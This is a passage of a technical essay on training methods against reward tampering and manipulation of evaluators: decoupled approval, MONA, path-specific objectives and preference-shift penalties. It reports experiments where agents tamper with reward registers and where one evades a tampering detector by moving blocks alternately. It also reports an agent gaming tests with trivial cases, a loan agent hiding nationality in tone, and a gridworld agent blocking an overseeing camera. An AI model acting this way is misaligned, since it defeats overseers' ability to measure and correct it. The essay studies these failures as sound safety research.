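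No algorithm can learn from feedback that the agent may corrupt in any way whatever. If the corruption replaced every score with the same number, for example, the scores would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume query-independent corruption, which adds the same amount whatever action the user is judging:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The added amount $c_{s'}$ can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about.

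### The algorithm and its proof

The main algorithm is a small change to policy gradient, a standard training method that adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ to make high-scoring actions more probable. It works as follows:

1. Set the initial parameters $\theta_0$.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
3. Draw an action $a$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$ and carry it out. Separately, draw a query $k$ from the same policy.
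4. Receive the next state $s'$, which depends on $a$, and the score $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$, which judges $k$.
5. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes $k$ more probable, so a high score reinforces the query instead of the action.
6. Return to step 2.

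If the agent used $a$ as its query in step 3, this would be ordinary policy gradient with approval as the reward.

Proposition 7 of the paper shows that query-independent corruption has no effect on the expected update. Substituting $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ for the score splits that update into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

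The first term is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval, so the proof has to show that the second is zero. The corruption $c_{s'}$ depends on the action, and the gradient depends on the query. Since the agent drew these independently, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second factor is

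$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out, however large it is. In ordinary training, the action and the query are the same, so the expectation doesn't factor in this way and the corruption stays.

The result concerns the average update, but each update still includes the corruption, so a large corruption makes learning noisier. The proposition also doesn't establish where training will end up. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update never lowers approval for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, but they don't prove that a neural network will reach the best policy.

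### A flattering assistant

Suppose an assistant can either help its user or flatter her. Say her undistorted approval is 5 for helping and 1 for flattery, but flattery raises the next score she gives by 10. In ordinary approval training, she scores what the assistant has just done, so helping gets 5, flattery gets 11, and the assistant learns to flatter.

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant flatters her. With decoupling, a query about helping gets an average score of $5 + 10p$ and a query about flattery gets $1 + 10p$, so helping scores 4 higher for every value of $p$.

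Now suppose that flattery raises only the scores she gives to flattery. Queries about helping always get 5, while queries about flattery still get $1 + 10p$ on average. Flattery scores higher when the assistant flatters her more than 40 percent of the time ($10p > 4$).

| How often the assistant flatters | Average scores if flattery raises every score | Average scores if flattery raises only its own |
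|---|---|---|
| 10% | Helping 6, flattery 2 | Helping 5, flattery 2 |
| 40% | Helping 9, flattery 5 | Helping 5, flattery 5 |
| 50% | Helping 10, flattery 6 | Helping 5, flattery 6 |
| 90% | Helping 14, flattery 10 | Helping 5, flattery 10 |

In the last column, the average update makes flattery rarer if the assistant flatters less than 40 percent of the time, and more common if it flatters more than that. An assistant that starts by flattering half the time will therefore tend toward always flattering, while one that starts at 10 percent will tend to stop. Decoupling still helps, since ordinary approval training would push the assistant toward flattery from any starting point. But the result now depends on how often the assistant flatters at first.

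The threshold is the gap in undistorted approval divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 40 would lower it to 10 percent. The threshold also falls if flattery's effect lasts. If flattery affected the next two scores and the assistant flattered a quarter of the time, it would influence about 44 percent of her scores, which is enough to favor flattery.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that these actions violate the assumption in many real settings. They suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold if the policy rarely chooses such actions, as in the example, but leave the proof to future work.

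The last column of the table is probably closer to how people behave when a system changes what they believe or want. A good mood might raise every score by a similar amount, but a new belief raises some scores relative to others. If an assistant convinces its user that a supplement cures headaches, she will approve more of recommending the supplement and less of sending her to a doctor. Bob, the conspiracy theorist from the previous section, comes to prefer what he used to object to.

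Decoupled approval can still work when influence affects some ratings more than others. Suppose users of the first section's recommender rate posts in proportion to the click rates given there. Polarization raises the rating of calm posts by 0.25 and of inflammatory posts by 0.30, so the corruption depends on which kind of post is queried. But moderate and polarized readers both rate calm posts higher, so decoupled training favors calm posts no matter how many readers are polarized. With two actions, the average update can favor the wrong one only if influence reverses some people's preference between them. However, the recommender would have to ask for ratings, because readers can't click on a post they haven't seen.

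### Why the diagram gives a different answer

Proposition 7 is about a learning algorithm, and its proof doesn't refer to a causal influence diagram. We can draw a matching diagram by making the query $K$ the only decision and the observed score $U$ the utility. The action $A$ and the evaluator's state of mind $E$ are chance nodes. The arrows are $K \to U$ and $A \to E \to U$.

No path runs from $K$ through $E$, so by the path criterion there is no incentive to influence the evaluator. The result is the same for both versions of the flattery example, because they differ only in the function that computes the score from $K$ and $E$, and the diagram shows which variables enter a function but not how they combine.

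Decoupled approval does remove the incentive for a single query, since asking the user about flattery rather than about helping doesn't change how she feels. But the same policy generates both the queries and the actions. An update that makes flattery a more common query also makes it a more common action, so the user will have been flattered more often when she next gives a score. The diagram omits this effect because it treats the action's probabilities as fixed, while training changes them. Everitt and colleagues' warning about mechanisms that adapt applies here too.

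Another option is to treat the whole policy as the decision, with arrows to both $A$ and $K$. A path then runs from the policy through the action and the evaluator to the score, so the criterion allows an incentive in both versions. This is too pessimistic when flattery raises every score equally. A policy that flatters with probability $p$ gets an average score of $(5 - 4p) + 10p = 5 + 6p$, which is highest when the policy always flatters. But the algorithm doesn't maximize this score, because its average update depends only on the $5 - 4p$ term. Neither this diagram nor the earlier one therefore fits both cases.

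Uesato and colleagues found a related problem when they applied decoupling to Q-learning. They prove that, under query-independent corruption, the difference between two actions' estimated values converges to the difference in their true approval, so the agent ends up ranking the actions correctly. But the proof requires a correction that makes updates larger for queries the policy is less likely to ask.

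Without the correction, the agent can learn to tamper even though the action and query are independent at every step. The policy changes during training, and when it favors tampering, the agent tends both to tamper and to query about tampering. Queries about tampering therefore coincide with inflated scores more often than other queries do. In a small test with true approvals of 1 and 0 and a corruption of 10, Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting values. The corrected algorithm favored the intended action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected one did so in 15, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none. All three used the same approval scores, so one could not have predicted from the objective alone which agents would tamper.

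For systems that work in language, the query-only diagram may also be missing an arrow. The user has to read a proposed message to judge it, and reading it may change her mind. The query then affects her state of mind directly, and a path runs from $K$ through $E$ to $U$. If reading a flattering message raises the score she gives it by 10, the message scores 11 and helping scores 5, however rarely the assistant sends flattery. Asking her to judge a neutral description of the message might reduce the effect. But Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling already makes evaluation harder, because evaluators must imagine the results of actions the agent didn't take.

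### The REALab experiments

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering. An agent moved around a room collecting small apples worth 1 each. It could also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Scores reached the agent through a register, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represented a number. The agent could change the score it received by picking up or pushing the blocks.

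The evaluator was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. Its approval of an action depended on how much reward it predicted the action would lead to, and it was not designed to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They averaged most results over two training runs with different random seeds, with 5,000 test episodes.

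| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably reflects accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often.

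Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing standard training with approval policy gradient, which lowered it by 60 percentage points. Decoupling lowered it by a further 12. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 points between seeds, so the 12-point drop is unlikely to be noise, although two seeds are very few. The gain in return from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much, since returns varied by up to 1. The 60-point drop can't all be credited to short-sighted optimization, because the approval agents also got step-by-step guidance from a network that could already do the task.

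The short-sighted approval agent collected apples as intended and did not go looking for registers. When its route took it past one, it threw the register to raise its score, then went back to the apples. Uesato and colleagues conclude that short-sightedness may be enough to prevent tampering when the opportunities lie far from the route of an agent doing its job well. In their second task, Seek-Avoid, the evaluator had been trained to avoid tampering, and no approval agent tampered in more than 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. An assistant that talks to its evaluator has an opportunity to sway her in every message, so short-sightedness alone would probably be less effective there.

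They also trained a detector to penalize tampering directly. It caught every tampering episode when they tested it on an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without triggering the detector. The main advantage of decoupled approval here is that it doesn't depend on recognizing tampering.

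The experiments offer some evidence that decoupling can work outside the proof's assumptions, because corruption in REALab is not exactly query-independent. They offer much less evidence about people, since agents could interfere with the evaluator's message but could not change the evaluator's judgment, and no human took part.

### Short-sighted training with language models

The more recent MONA method keeps the short-sighted optimization but drops the decoupling, so the overseer judges the action the agent actually proposes or takes. The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. In the flattery example, MONA would give flattery a reward of 11. *MONA* states that the method cannot prevent sycophancy in single responses.

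MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as an agent setting up an easy evaluation for itself and then exploiting it. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, even trivial ones, and for code that passed its own tests. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only the latter let the reward for the code reinforce the choice of tests.

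After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but did better on independent tests that neither agent had seen. The results were consistent over ten seeds. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

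In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its performance. The MONA agent averaged roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

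In the third task, a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. It could earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Ordinary training produced this behavior in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7 percent. MONA produced the blocking behavior in 0 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 99.9 percent. MONA also removed the blocking behavior from an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so it did more than keep the agent from discovering it.

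#### When approval depends on what happens next

An overseer might want to see how an action turns out before approving it. The researchers tried an automated version of this in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a separate copy of the model that stayed fixed during training, and based approval on how well the copy's decision matched the rewarded one. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because tone influenced the copy's decision.

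*MONA* warns that the same could happen if a human overseer completed the task herself and based her approval of the agent's step on the results. The agent would then have an incentive to nudge her toward particular choices. To avoid this, she should approve of a step because she can see in advance why it would help. Her later choices then can't affect her approval, but her first impression of the step can still be wrong.

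#### What it costs

MONA agents can learn long-term strategies only to the extent that the overseer recognizes their value. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that initially looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move would not have approved of it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In theory, a short-sighted agent would be optimal if approval were perfect, but to give perfect approval, a human overseer would need to know the long-term value of every action.

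In the gridworld, agents trained with poor-quality approval needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but the camera trick returned once the horizon was long enough. In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought the risks were still limited and monitoring was a better first step. They proposed it for more capable systems whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate.

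Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when approval comes from a trained model. The original gridworld experiment computed approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which real overseers don't have. Heath instead trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

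This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and mostly failed at the task. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into a hole may not have learned to exploit a second box either. Heath also used the original experiment's stored results for the comparison with ordinary training, so no one has yet independently tested the 91.5 and 0 percent figures with new full-length training.

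## Can an objective be made to ignore gains that come through the person?

Designers can rewrite the objective so that it leaves out whatever the system gains by changing the user. Everitt and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for a recommender that maximizes clicks. A separately trained model would predict which posts the user would click on if she still had her original opinions, and the recommender would earn reward for those predicted clicks instead of the actual ones.

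In the new diagram, the utility node has arrows from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions, but not from her influenced opinions. By the path criterion, then, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on her influenced opinions. It still has one on the predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts she will like.

The reader in the running example starts out moderate. The redesigned recommender scores posts using that initial opinion, which gives calm posts 0.50 and inflammatory posts 0.40, so it shows calm posts. As a result, the company's actual click rate falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

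The predictions have to be about the original reader. If the model learns from people whose opinions have already shifted, its predictions will include the clicks gained by shifting them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw that post by itself. This works if it takes several posts to polarize someone, because she is still moderate when she decides whether to click on the first one. But in the running example, inflammatory posts polarize the reader before she decides whether to click, so showing them separately would still give 0.70.

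### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), turned this redesign into a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may be unable to rank them or think it unethical to build a ranking into a product. Stock prices are another, because deliberately influencing them may be illegal.

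For delicate variables, Farquhar and colleagues don't look for a better reward. They train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths and leaves out those that run through the delicate variable. Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow later. The agent scores a possible action $a$ by

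$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon),$$

which is the utility it would get by taking $a$ if $Z$ developed as it would have after $\bar a$. This is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, but here it is part of the objective. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Simulate how $Z$ would develop after the default action.
2. For each possible action, simulate everything else, but give $Z$ the values from step 1.
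3. Add up the rewards and take the action with the highest total. In the real world, $Z$ responds to that action as usual.
4. Repeat the calculation at the next decision, starting from the state that has actually resulted.

With calm posts as the default, the scores are the same as before, 0.50 for calm posts and 0.40 for inflammatory ones. With inflammatory posts as the default, the recommender scores both options by a polarized reader's clicks, and calm posts still score higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The default would change which posts score higher if polarization reversed people's preferences. For example, if polarized readers clicked on inflammatory posts at a rate of 0.80, those posts would score higher under an inflammatory default.

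Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled option is to simulate $Z$ under a policy the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how $Z$ tends to change by itself, or hold $Z$ fixed. Several methods from earlier sections fit this scheme. Current-reward optimization holds the reward function fixed, and counterfactual reward functions use a trusted policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's current policy, sampled a second time. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the usual convergence results don't apply if the default depends on the current policy, which is consistent with the trouble Uesato and colleagues had with Q-learning.

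The proof that the objective removes the incentive starts by deleting every arrow into $Z$ from the current action and from the parts of the world it affects. No directed path then runs from the action to $Z$, so the path criterion rules out an incentive. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal in this altered model, so it has the incentives shown in the altered diagram. The proof requires only that the values inserted for $Z$ don't depend on the action, even indirectly, so they don't have to be accurate.

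### An agent that doesn't care

The path-specific agent ignores its effect on the delicate variable, but it doesn't protect that variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. His position is the delicate variable, so the path-specific agent scores each action as if he will stay where he is.

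| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes him, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after pushing him by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues see the last agent's flexibility as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't aim for. But the agent also has no reason to help the man out of the river.

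Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment uses a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

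Over 100 runs, all three ways of choosing the values of $Z$ reduced the drift in preferences, and simulating a random recommender worked marginally better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced recommendation accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15 percent to training time. But preferences still drifted. Even entirely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

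The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences in many directions, but they add that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. In an earlier variant of the running example, inflammatory posts get a click rate of 0.70 whatever the reader's opinion. Holding her opinion fixed doesn't change any scores, so the path-specific recommender keeps polarizing her. A recommender can use the same posts whether or not it is trying to change anyone's opinion, so it is hard to see why opinions would be vulnerable only when it is trying.

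Koen Holtman, the commenter who gave the example of cat and panda posts, also describes the redesigned recommender as indifferent. He prefers to say that the redesign suppresses an incentive, because other incentives may remain. In his example, if we leave out the user's new enthusiasm for pandas, five panda posts average about 0.66 clicks instead of 2. Five cat posts average 0.97, so the redesigned recommender shows cats. Indifference is enough to prevent the manipulation here because the panda posts were worth showing only for their effect on the user's opinion.

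### The reader nobody has seen

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman questioned whether the redesign would change a system's behavior at all. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one. Under the redesign, the matchmaking system would be judged by what the player would have bought if his ranking of the weapons had not changed.

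Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but works equally well. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one his opponent uses. He would buy the cheaper one under his original ranking, so the redesigned system has nothing to gain by showing him the flashy one.

If the opponent uses a mace instead of the flashy sword, a player who loses also starts to learn how to fight with a mace, so his skills change along with his ranking. The new objective requires a prediction about a player who has learned from the mace but still ranks the two weapons equally, and no such player exists in the data. One model might predict that he would buy the longsword, while another might attribute mace purchases to the new skills and predict that he would buy the mace. Both models fit everything that has happened, but with the second, the system keeps matching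 new players against opponents with maces.

The running example has the same problem, because the click logs never include a moderate reader looking at inflammatory posts.

| Posts | Opinion | Ever observed? | Click rate in model A | Click rate in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Moderate | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inflammatory | Polarized | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Inflammatory | Moderate | No | 0.40 | 0.70 |

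With model A, the redesigned recommender chooses calm posts by 0.50 to 0.40. With model B, it chooses inflammatory posts by 0.70 to 0.50, exactly as it did before the redesign. A smaller error would have the same effect, since any estimate above 0.50 is enough, and 0.50 is a third of the way from 0.40 to 0.70. Armstrong and Gorman expect learned models to err in this direction, because manipulative actions go together with high reward in the data.

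The proof still holds under model B. The objective contains no path through the reader's influenced opinion, so the recommender has no incentive to change that opinion. By Ward and colleagues' test, which uses the agent's own model of the world, the recommender also doesn't intend to polarize her. But she still becomes polarized, and she clicks because of it.

More data may not solve the problem. If a few readers stay moderate after seeing inflammatory posts, the estimate comes entirely from them, and they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a player who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because he is an artist and likes its looks. The system would choose opponents for everyone based on how this one artist behaves.

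#### The replies

Carey and colleagues' new term, instrumental control incentive, distinguishes deliberate control from side effects, but it doesn't help with model B, where the prediction itself is wrong. In June 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the limitations they were analyzing included the issues Armstrong and Gorman had raised. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues treated the problem as one of stability and called for further study.

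Holtman thought the game example left too much out of the diagram. He added the player's skills as a separate node and suggested holding them at their original value too. The system would then get no credit for purchases that result from changes in the player's ranking or skills. But each variable held fixed in this way makes the system worse at its job. Holtman remarks that designers willing to go that far could more easily pick opponents at random.

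He also doubted that designers could get the data they need. A recommender would need an accurate model of each user's original opinions, and one user's past clicks are too few to build it. Real systems pool clicks from many users and sort people into interest groups, which makes it difficult to separate opinions before a post from opinions after it. Learning from only one post per user would avoid the problem but discard most of the data, so recommendations might become much worse for both profit and users' satisfaction.

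### What experiments can reveal

Statisticians had met the same difficulty in medicine. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The drug's natural direct effect is the difference it would make if each patient took only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. Measuring this would require observing the same patient both with and without the drug, but a randomized trial compares different patients. Pearl concludes that standard experiments can't generally measure natural direct effects without further assumptions.

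The redesigned recommender ranks posts by a natural direct effect. With the reader's opinion held at moderate, switching from calm to inflammatory posts changes the click rate by 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. Under Model B, the natural direct effect is +0.20, which equals the total effect.

For a single decision, one can calculate the effect from data if nothing outside the diagram influences both opinion and clicks. The expected clicks from posts $d$, with opinion as it would be after the default posts $\bar d$, are then

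$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}] = \sum_o \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, o]\; P(o \mid \bar d).$$

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that Pearl's derivation needs strong assumptions about how counterfactuals relate to one another. Structural causal influence models make these assumptions by treating the exogenous variables as independent. The artist's case violates them because the same trait keeps his ranking unchanged and makes him buy the mace.

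In the running example, calm posts leave every reader moderate, so the sum reduces to $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{inflammatory, moderate}]$. This number is missing from the click logs, and an experimenter could measure it only by keeping readers moderate while they look at inflammatory posts.

#### When even perfect experiments aren't enough

With several decisions, the effect may be impossible to determine even from unlimited experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, work out exactly when this happens, assuming that nothing outside the diagram affects more than one variable in it. They call a path blocked if the calculation leaves out the effect along it. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ cannot be identified if and only if there is some variable $W$ with

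- an unblocked path from $X$ to $W$,
- an unblocked path from $W$ to $Y$, and
- a blocked path from $W$ to $Y$.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads patients to take antibiotics, which affect survival too. If we leave out the effect of antibiotics on survival, pneumonia corresponds to $W$, and no experiment can identify the rest of AZT's effect. AZT can also cause headaches, for which patients take painkillers. In the model, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so leaving out the painkillers' effect does not cause this problem.

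A recommender that shows posts on two days can have the same problem. Suppose that after the first day's posts, a reader either stays on the site or leaves. If she stays, she comes to trust the site. The next day she clicks only if she stayed and trusts it. Half of all readers stay after calm posts, and half stay after inflammatory ones.

To score inflammatory posts while protecting her trust, with calm posts as the default, we let her stay or leave as she would after inflammatory posts but set her trust to what it would have been after calm ones. Half of all readers then click if the same readers stay after either kind of post, but nobody clicks if inflammatory posts keep exactly the readers who would have left after calm ones. An experimenter who randomized the posts, forced readers to stay or leave, and set their trust directly would get the same results in either scenario. Whether she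 stays is the variable $W$, because it affects her clicks both directly and through her trust.

According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), the corresponding condition for ordinary direct and indirect effects is that the treatment must not cause anything that confounds the intermediate variable and the outcome. The player's skills violate this condition if they also affect his ranking of the weapons. Holding the skills fixed too, as Holtman suggested, would remove this violation.

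Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one time step in their general model. They propose calculating the effects in a simulator, where the designer has written the functions and can run the same user twice. But the result depends on whether the simulated users react as real ones do, including in combinations of circumstances that never occur.

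Another response is to ask a question that a trial could answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that requires neither nested counterfactuals nor interventions on the intermediate variable. Suppose the tone of a post affects clicks only directly, while its claims affect them only by changing opinions. Researchers could then test posts that make calm claims in an inflammatory tone. This separation between tone and claims is doubtful, but a trial could give evidence about it.

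*MONA* avoids these counterfactuals by cutting the paths through later states, whether or not those states involve a person. A designer leaves out later rewards when training an action and doesn't need to predict how an uninfluenced person would behave. A path-specific objective that protected the overseer's opinion would also have to cut the path from that opinion to her approval.

### Penalizing the change instead

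Designers can also give the system an incentive to avoid changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimate before deployment how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then penalize shifts that differ from ones they consider safe.

They first train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts those preferences into probabilities of choosing each item. By repeatedly simulating a choice and adding it to the user's history, they can predict how her preferences would develop under a recommender she has never used. They then train that recommender on simulated users to maximize

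$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_{\text{actual}} + w_1\, G_{\text{initial}} + w_2\, G_{\text{random}}\big].$$

Here $G_{\text{actual}}$ is the user's engagement under the preferences she actually develops. $G_{\text{initial}}$ evaluates the same choices by her initial preferences, and $G_{\text{random}}$ evaluates them by the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much $G_{\text{initial}}$ and $G_{\text{random}}$ count.

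Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They gave the three terms equal weight and designed the simulation so that some preferences led to higher engagement than others. The table shows totals for recommenders trained and evaluated with the users' true behavior.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
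|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users' preferences into one narrow region, and its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss in engagement slight. The rise in the sum is less informative, because the penalized recommenders were trained on that sum.

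In practice, designers would have only the learned model of users. A long-term recommender trained on that model with the penalty achieved a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. It therefore ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the manipulative recommender was more than twice the true sum.

The learned model also depends on the assumed formula for users' choices. Carroll and colleagues say that inferring preferences seems too difficult without this assumption or a similar one. The formula fills the gap that Armstrong and Gorman identified, because it predicts what a moderate reader would do with inflammatory posts even if no moderate reader has ever seen them. Carroll and colleagues also tried a wrong formula and found that errors in predicting users' choices were a good sign of how wrong it was. But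 models A and B predict every observed choice equally well, so this check could not distinguish between them.

#### What the penalty counts

The penalized objective still includes the clicks gained by changing someone, so the penalty has to outweigh them. In the running example, random recommendations would polarize half the readers. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Posts | Actual clicks | By initial opinion | By opinion under random posts | Sum |
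|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.625 |
| Inflammatory | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

The recommender would still choose to show inflammatory posts, but by a narrow margin. If the objective used only actual clicks and initial opinion, initial opinion would need more than twice the weight of actual clicks to change that choice. The path-specific objective doesn't need such a weight because it leaves out actual clicks.

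A penalty can also prevent side effects that a path-specific objective ignores, depending on how designers measure the change. Carroll and colleagues measure a shift by how much it alters the value of the items a user picks. If readers click on inflammatory posts at a rate of 0.70 whatever their opinion, this measure gives no penalty for polarizing them. A penalty on polarization itself would work if it exceeded the 0.20 clicks gained by showing inflammatory posts, but it would also give the recommender an incentive to manage readers' opinions, as Carey observed.

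The baseline raises a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues consider initial preferences a very crude standard, since a system that followed it strictly would try to stop people from changing. Ideally, they would compare a user with the person she would become if she could see all the available content and choose freely among it. In practice, they use random recommendations as a substitute, because the system then does not influence what she sees. But a random selection still reflects what is on the platform. If most of the posts were inflammatory, the random baseline would include considerable polarization, and the penalty would treat that polarization as natural.

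## Do trained systems follow the incentives that the diagrams show?

Instrumental control incentives are defined in terms of optimal policies, which training rarely produces. A trained system may do worse on the stated objective than an optimal policy would, or it may have learned to pursue a different objective.

### Between the diagram and the trained system

Suppose inflammatory posts take a day to polarize the reader in the running example. She starts out moderate and sees one post on each of two days. Two calm posts average 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 clicks, while an inflammatory post followed by a calm one averages 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15. The best policy for total clicks therefore polarizes her on the first day. But a recommender that learns by trial and error may not discover this policy before training ends if it rarely tries inflammatory posts. If training credits each post only with its own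 click, the recommender won't learn the policy at all, because the inflammatory post averages 0.10 fewer clicks than a calm one on the first day, and the calm post on the second day gets the credit for the later gain.

A system can also learn to pursue something other than its stated objective, as the CoinRun agent did by running to the end of the level. Developers can cause a similar mismatch without noticing. If they train many short-sighted recommenders and keep the ones that get the most clicks on the second day, they select for recommenders that polarize readers on the first day.

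*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for these gaps. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-day example, the incentive to polarize the reader is present, but it is hidden from a learner that credits each post only with its own click.

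The path criterion tests only whether an incentive can be present. A trained system may still fail to pursue an incentive that the criterion allows. When the criterion rules an incentive out, it does so only for the utility in the diagram, so the result is of little use if training selects for a different quantity.

A system that manipulates people may only be imitating its training text, so manipulative behavior alone doesn't show that the system is following the incentive in the diagram. To test that, an experimenter has to change whether influence is rewarded, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behavior changes.

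### An early simulation

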